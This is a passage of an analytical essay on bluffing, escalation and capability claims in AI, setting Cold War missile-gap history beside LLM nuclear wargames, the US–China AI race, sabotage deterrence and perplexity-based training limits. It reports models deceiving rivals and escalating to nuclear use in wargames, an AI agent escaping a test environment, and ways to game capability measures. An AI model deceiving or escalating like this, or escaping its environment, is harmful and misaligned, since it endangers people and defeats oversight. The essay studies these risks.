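In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 struck harder than it had announced because of an accident. He describes the model earning a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then exploiting it to strike. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an action worth 725, a campaign of several nuclear strikes, but an accident turned this into all-out war, which was recorded as 1,000. If Payne's other figures count accidents in the same way, they overstate how often the models deceived each other.

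The timing of the announcements also limits what they can show about bluffing. According to an appendix, each side saw the other's announcement and action together, after the turn ended, though another passage describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn. If the appendix is right, a false announcement could not mislead the opponent about the move it described and could only affect how the opponent interpreted later moves.

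### How opponents responded to threats

Opponents seldom backed down. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which include mere hints, and after 14 or 18 per cent of actual nuclear uses (Payne gives both figures). Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 27 per cent were followed by a de-escalation. No model chose any of the eight concession options. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

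Telling whether threats made opponents more stubborn would also require knowing how often those opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves. The rules themselves favoured escalation, because the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon. In the first-strike scenario, both models received the instruction that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

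These results show how the models behaved in a contest where restraint was a disadvantage, so they are weak evidence about whether threats provoke a rival that has other ways to protect itself.

### Can credibility embolden?

In ordinary deterrence theory, two sides should both hold back if they believe each other's threats. Payne argues that belief can also make them bolder, depending on what each side is credible about.

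In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint, and it did. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Khrushchev's private message to Nixon about Berlin carried a similar risk.

In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 acted far more aggressively and won six of eight. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs shortly before losing. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

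He also argues that credible resolve can speed up a conflict, because two sides that each expect the other to fight may both escalate early. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself.

| Pairing | Credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
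| Gemini against Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

A nuclear-level action in this table does not always mean nuclear use. GPT-5.2 never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons when it played itself.

The table gives little support to the idea that credibility speeds up conflict. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first, and the two pairs with high credibility had the shortest and the longest games. The models also played different scenarios, and only Gemini's had a deadline. One game each is not enough to separate the effect of credibility from that of the scenario or the model's general tendencies. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. GPT-5.2's restraint is more convincing evidence because it rests on several games and a clear mechanism.

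### Other wargames

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's games, and no full replication seems to have appeared. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) presents a test of how current models answer nuclear-policy questions, not how they play against a rival.

The closest thing to a replication gave quite different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first they set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the experimenters told Red to settle the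 dispute on its own terms.

In the second test, one side actually became stronger, and the other did not attack it. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from a game's goals than from the models. They do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the format of the moves.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and discuss their doubts in secret. If this is right, models have presumably learned from many of Khrushchev's boasts and very little of the secret reporting that described them as "idle talk".

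*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, did let agents arm. It simulated eight nations, with one model playing all of them in each run, and tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated and tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the most escalatory of the five models tested was the only one that developers had not trained on human ratings of its answers. All five are now obsolete. The experiment did not test responses to false claims of strength, so it shows that agents can start an arms race without a bluff, much as some historians think Americans did in the 1950s.

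### What carries over from 1957–1961

Experiments have shown that AI agents mislead rivals in bargaining and overrate themselves, and that rewarding one model only for profit made it less honest. None of these experiments gave an agent a secret level of strength, let it boast to a rival, and then let the rival choose between arming, attacking and checking the claim. The idea that a false claim would lead a rival agent to arm or attack still rests only on an analogy with the Cold War.

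Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could allow messages in half the games and vary the price of weapons and inspections. If agents behave like the rival in the earlier example, they should arm more when weapons are cheap and less when they can inspect quickly. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of one model would be enough to answer their own question about goals.

Experimenters can replay a crisis with AI models and change one thing, whereas historians cannot test what would have happened if Khrushchev had boasted less in 1957. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which every model receives the same nine rounds of history and decides only the tenth. The experimenters vary only the language of the instructions.

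A rival could also test a copy of an agent's model before facing it, which Washington could not do with Khrushchev. But GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline that tests in one setting could badly mislead a rival about how the agent would behave in another. Copying the model also would not reveal what money, computers or weapons the agent controls, so the rival would not learn how strong the agent is.

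In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. In games that resemble the Cold War, a model playing a leader like Khrushchev may similarly be repeating history instead of responding to its rival. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose failures in AI agents but cannot show that an agent is safe enough to inform real decisions.

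Inspection might expose some bluffs much faster than it did in the Cold War. American analysts spent years searching for launch sites, whereas anyone with Payne's logs, including a rival, could check a model's announcement against its private choice in seconds. But logs show what an agent's owner told it about its strength, which may be false, and a model's written reasoning may not explain its actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no current method can verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An owner may also refuse inspection for the same reason Khrushchev did.

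Agents can also respond faster than governments. The United States took years to build its missiles, but an agent could respond to a false claim within seconds. That speed would be dangerous if checking the claim took longer, though automated checks might be just as fast. None of these experiments measures the effect of speed, since Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns and not the time to think.

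Agents that share training may make the same mistakes. Suppose two evenly matched agents compete for a prize, and each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight that would cost it a tenth of the prize. Each expects to gain 60 per cent of the prize by fighting and will accept no less in a settlement, so they cannot agree. If each correctly estimated its chance at 50 per cent, it would accept 40 per cent, leaving a fifth of the prize to divide between them. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, including models from different developers.

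Shared training could sometimes help agents judge each other, because an agent that assumes its rival thinks as it does will be right more often if the rival is a copy. But shared training would be a serious weakness in a group of advisers. The Army and Navy disputed the Air Force's high missile estimates, whereas five copies of one model would probably make the same error, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

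## Claims about AI capability between developers and states

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek had trained it with far less computing power than most people thought necessary. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China ahead.

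DeepSeek's R1 resembles Sputnik more than Khrushchev's speeches. It was a real achievement, and DeepSeek published the model so that anyone could run it. As in 1957, people disagreed about how much unseen strength the achievement implied.

### Spending to stay ahead

Some investors feared that an efficient model might persuade Americans that they needed fewer data centres, and the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. US officials concluded that the country needed more of them, and called for more energy and faster construction.

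DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a weakened chip made for sale in China under American export controls. American officials treated DeepSeek's success as a reason for tighter controls, but if it had failed, they could have said the controls were working. Chinese state media made an equally self-serving argument, that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate. Liu and Widder conclude that officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and later cite the results as proof of a race.

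*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives other American examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. OpenAI argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. In January 2026 the defence secretary issued a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, points out that the memorandum presupposed an "AI arms race".

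It is hard to say how much spending came from fear of China. Companies also build data centres to sell AI services, and would have built many of them without a foreign rival.

American successes have alarmed China too. In 2017 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. According to the Hudson Institute, this galvanised Chinese observers instead of intimidating them, and the government mobilised the country to lead in AI. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes similar anxiety after ChatGPT appeared. One Chinese response was to regulate generative AI for the sake of domestic stability, so fear of a rival's lead does not always make a government speed up.

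A false claim matters most when a government would prefer not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual argument for racing as a game between two states, in which each state scores 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so a false claim doesn't change the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the argument leaves out the dangers of racing, such as losing control of the AI.

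Suppose, for illustration, that those dangers reduce the value of racing alone to 2.5 and of both racing to 1. A state should now race only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to race. A boast that raised its estimate of that likelihood from 20 to 40 per cent could start a race that neither side wanted.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

A developer that seems to be ahead can attract investors, customers and researchers who want to work on the best models. Governments get prestige from a national lead and may hope it deters rivals. Singh complains that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. A company can also gain by exaggerating its rival's strength, as American missile makers did, because a frightened government may offer it contracts or lighter regulation.

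But a developer may prefer to look weaker if it wants to avoid regulation or keep competitors from copying its methods. A Chinese company may also hope that appearing weaker will discourage tighter export controls. When DeepSeek released its V4 model, it acknowledged that the model trailed the best American systems by three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. The admission may simply have been honest, since outsiders could test the model.

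A company that calls its AI dangerous is also calling it powerful, so a warning can also be a boast. But companies have sometimes backed these warnings with actions that put them at a disadvantage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paused training too, and leaders of both companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed.

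### How much the American lead is worth

Estimates of the American lead in AI are fairly close together. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan put it at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said six to nine months, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated about seven. By contrast, the highest American forecast of the Soviet missile force in August 1960 was more than three times the lowest. Analysts can test released AI models, but neither country can easily see what the other has not released.

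The main dispute is about how much the American lead over China matters. Sullivan worries that it is narrowing. The Stanford speaker's point that absolute capability also matters is a better reason for concern. If the best American model can help an attacker disable a power grid, a Chinese model nine months behind will be able to do so nine months later.

Others think the danger is inflated. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He expects this lead to matter more as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The lead could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled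 its chips and American companies could not.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for asserting that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger without showing how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so a lead of a few months may make little difference on the battlefield.

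The comparison with the missile gap applies to the argument that China is about to overtake the United States, but not to the concern about absolute capability, because a dangerous model can do harm even if its owner is behind. Some people who promoted the competition with China also had no commercial motive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

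### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists think advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way everywhere and keep doing so. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to act first.

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole control of dominant AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have little reason to make the attempt if it expected rivals to sabotage its project. Those rivals could begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training of a model, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally bomb the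 data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already close to this situation. They wanted to make it safer by clarifying how sabotage would escalate, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more information about AI projects. Their case is somewhat persuasive, because large data centres are easy to spot and damage, and can be disabled without killing anyone.

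The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states cannot see each other's AI progress well enough, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one. Satellites can find data centres, as they once found missile sites, but they cannot detect a better training method. It is also not obvious when ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. Sabotage might only delay a project and provoke retaliation.

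The idea also depends on a decisive advantage being possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the leading state would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. This would be very difficult against a rival with nuclear weapons. But rivals might act on their fear of such an advantage even if the fear was mistaken.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely sabotage is.

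### The danger of claiming to be nearly there

If a state falsely claims to have a powerful AI system, its rivals will probably spend more on their own. A false claim to be a year away from a decisive advantage is more dangerous, because it gives rivals a deadline for stopping that state. In the preventive-war models, a rival is most tempted to attack when the weapon seems close but cannot yet protect its owner.

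Sabotage could strengthen the temptation because the attacker would lose less than in a war. In the earlier worked example, the rival's expected loss from doing nothing was 100*p*, where *p* was its belief that the claimant was strong, and it armed once *p* passed 0.29. Suppose that sabotage brings a certain loss of 10 but reduces the possible harm from 100 to 40, for an expected loss of 10 + 40*p*. The rival would then choose sabotage once *p* passed about 0.17. These numbers are invented, and fear of nuclear retaliation would make the rival less willing to launch any attack that the victim could trace.

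The claimant would also struggle to take the claim back, because opening its known data centres would not prove that it had no secret project elsewhere.

Company leaders often predict that they will soon build extremely powerful AI. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both may well have been sincere, but a foreign government could react to an honest mistake as it would to a bluff. It may also treat a company's forecast as a statement about national power. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. There is no public evidence that any government has planned an attack because of such a forecast.

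### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They consider four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Paying for research on AI that respects sovereignty |
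| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Leaving assets with a third party as a deposit |

Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive state has more reason to bear them. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to any leading state, and that an aggressive one expects to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 50, while an aggressive state would accept up to 150. Bearing the cost therefore doesn't show rivals that a state is restrained.

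Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise would be greater than 100. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power might not care what other governments thought.

A deposit of 120 that the state would lose by attacking could also be enough. Patell and Guest suggest housing American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. However, the United States might seize the chips first, and a deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. A restrained government could also make the promise and then be replaced by an aggressive one.

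A stronger option is to build AI systems that could not or would not help dominate other countries. But developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that there were no secret systems without the same limits.

Reassurance can alarm a rival. If the United States announced special rules for AI-derived weapons, other governments might conclude that it would soon have some. Restraint is easier to show when rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent an attack. A state that boasts about coming dominance removes those doubts and then has to offer much more reassurance.

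### Outside evaluators and counts of computing power

An evaluator with access to a company can test its claims better than an outsider can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Eisenhower had a similar problem when he denied the missile gap without showing his photographs. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

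The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese official might not trust an American nonprofit's tests, however good they were.

Computing power is easier to count, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws based on the scale of training assume that bigger training runs are the main route to better AI. Developers have found other routes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations each, far below outside estimates. Better methods had contributed more to the models' capability than outsiders thought, so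 a count of calculations alone would have understated it.

How a developer uses its computing power matters, as well as how much it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

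### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token, or piece of text, a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2. If the probability were always one-quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

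Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. He also proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind on 30 November. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

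Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. A limit on loss could push companies to rely more on that stage, which has safety problems of its own.

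Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. According to Faisal, both had a loss of about 0.90, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

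Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If the passage is 130 tokens for one model and 160 for the other, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75.

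Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company could manipulate its model's perplexity score. In their extreme example, a very capable model never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear incapable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. A company has reason to report a low perplexity if it wants to impress investors, but a high one if it wants to stay within a limit. Auditors would therefore have to check for hidden capability as well as exaggeration.

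Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a third party could test every company on the same text, and that developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the limit could then advance very quickly. This could also worry a foreign rival, which would have less time to react.

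According to Faisal, Kaplan prefers to combine measures of how capable finished models are, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. This approach would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but companies would have to reveal more.

### What a successful check could reveal

An accurate inspection can create dangers of its own. Proof that a country was close to a decisive advantage would remove the doubt that had kept rivals from sabotaging its AI project. If the inspection showed that the country was far behind, a stronger rival might press its demands harder, as Khrushchev feared when he refused American flights over the Soviet Union. Inspectors could also learn methods that helped a competitor catch up.

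Inspectors could reduce these risks by reporting only whether a developer had crossed an agreed limit. A rival would then learn that the developer was below the limit without learning how far below, or how it had trained its models. But this would work only if both governments trusted the inspectors and believed there were no hidden data centres.
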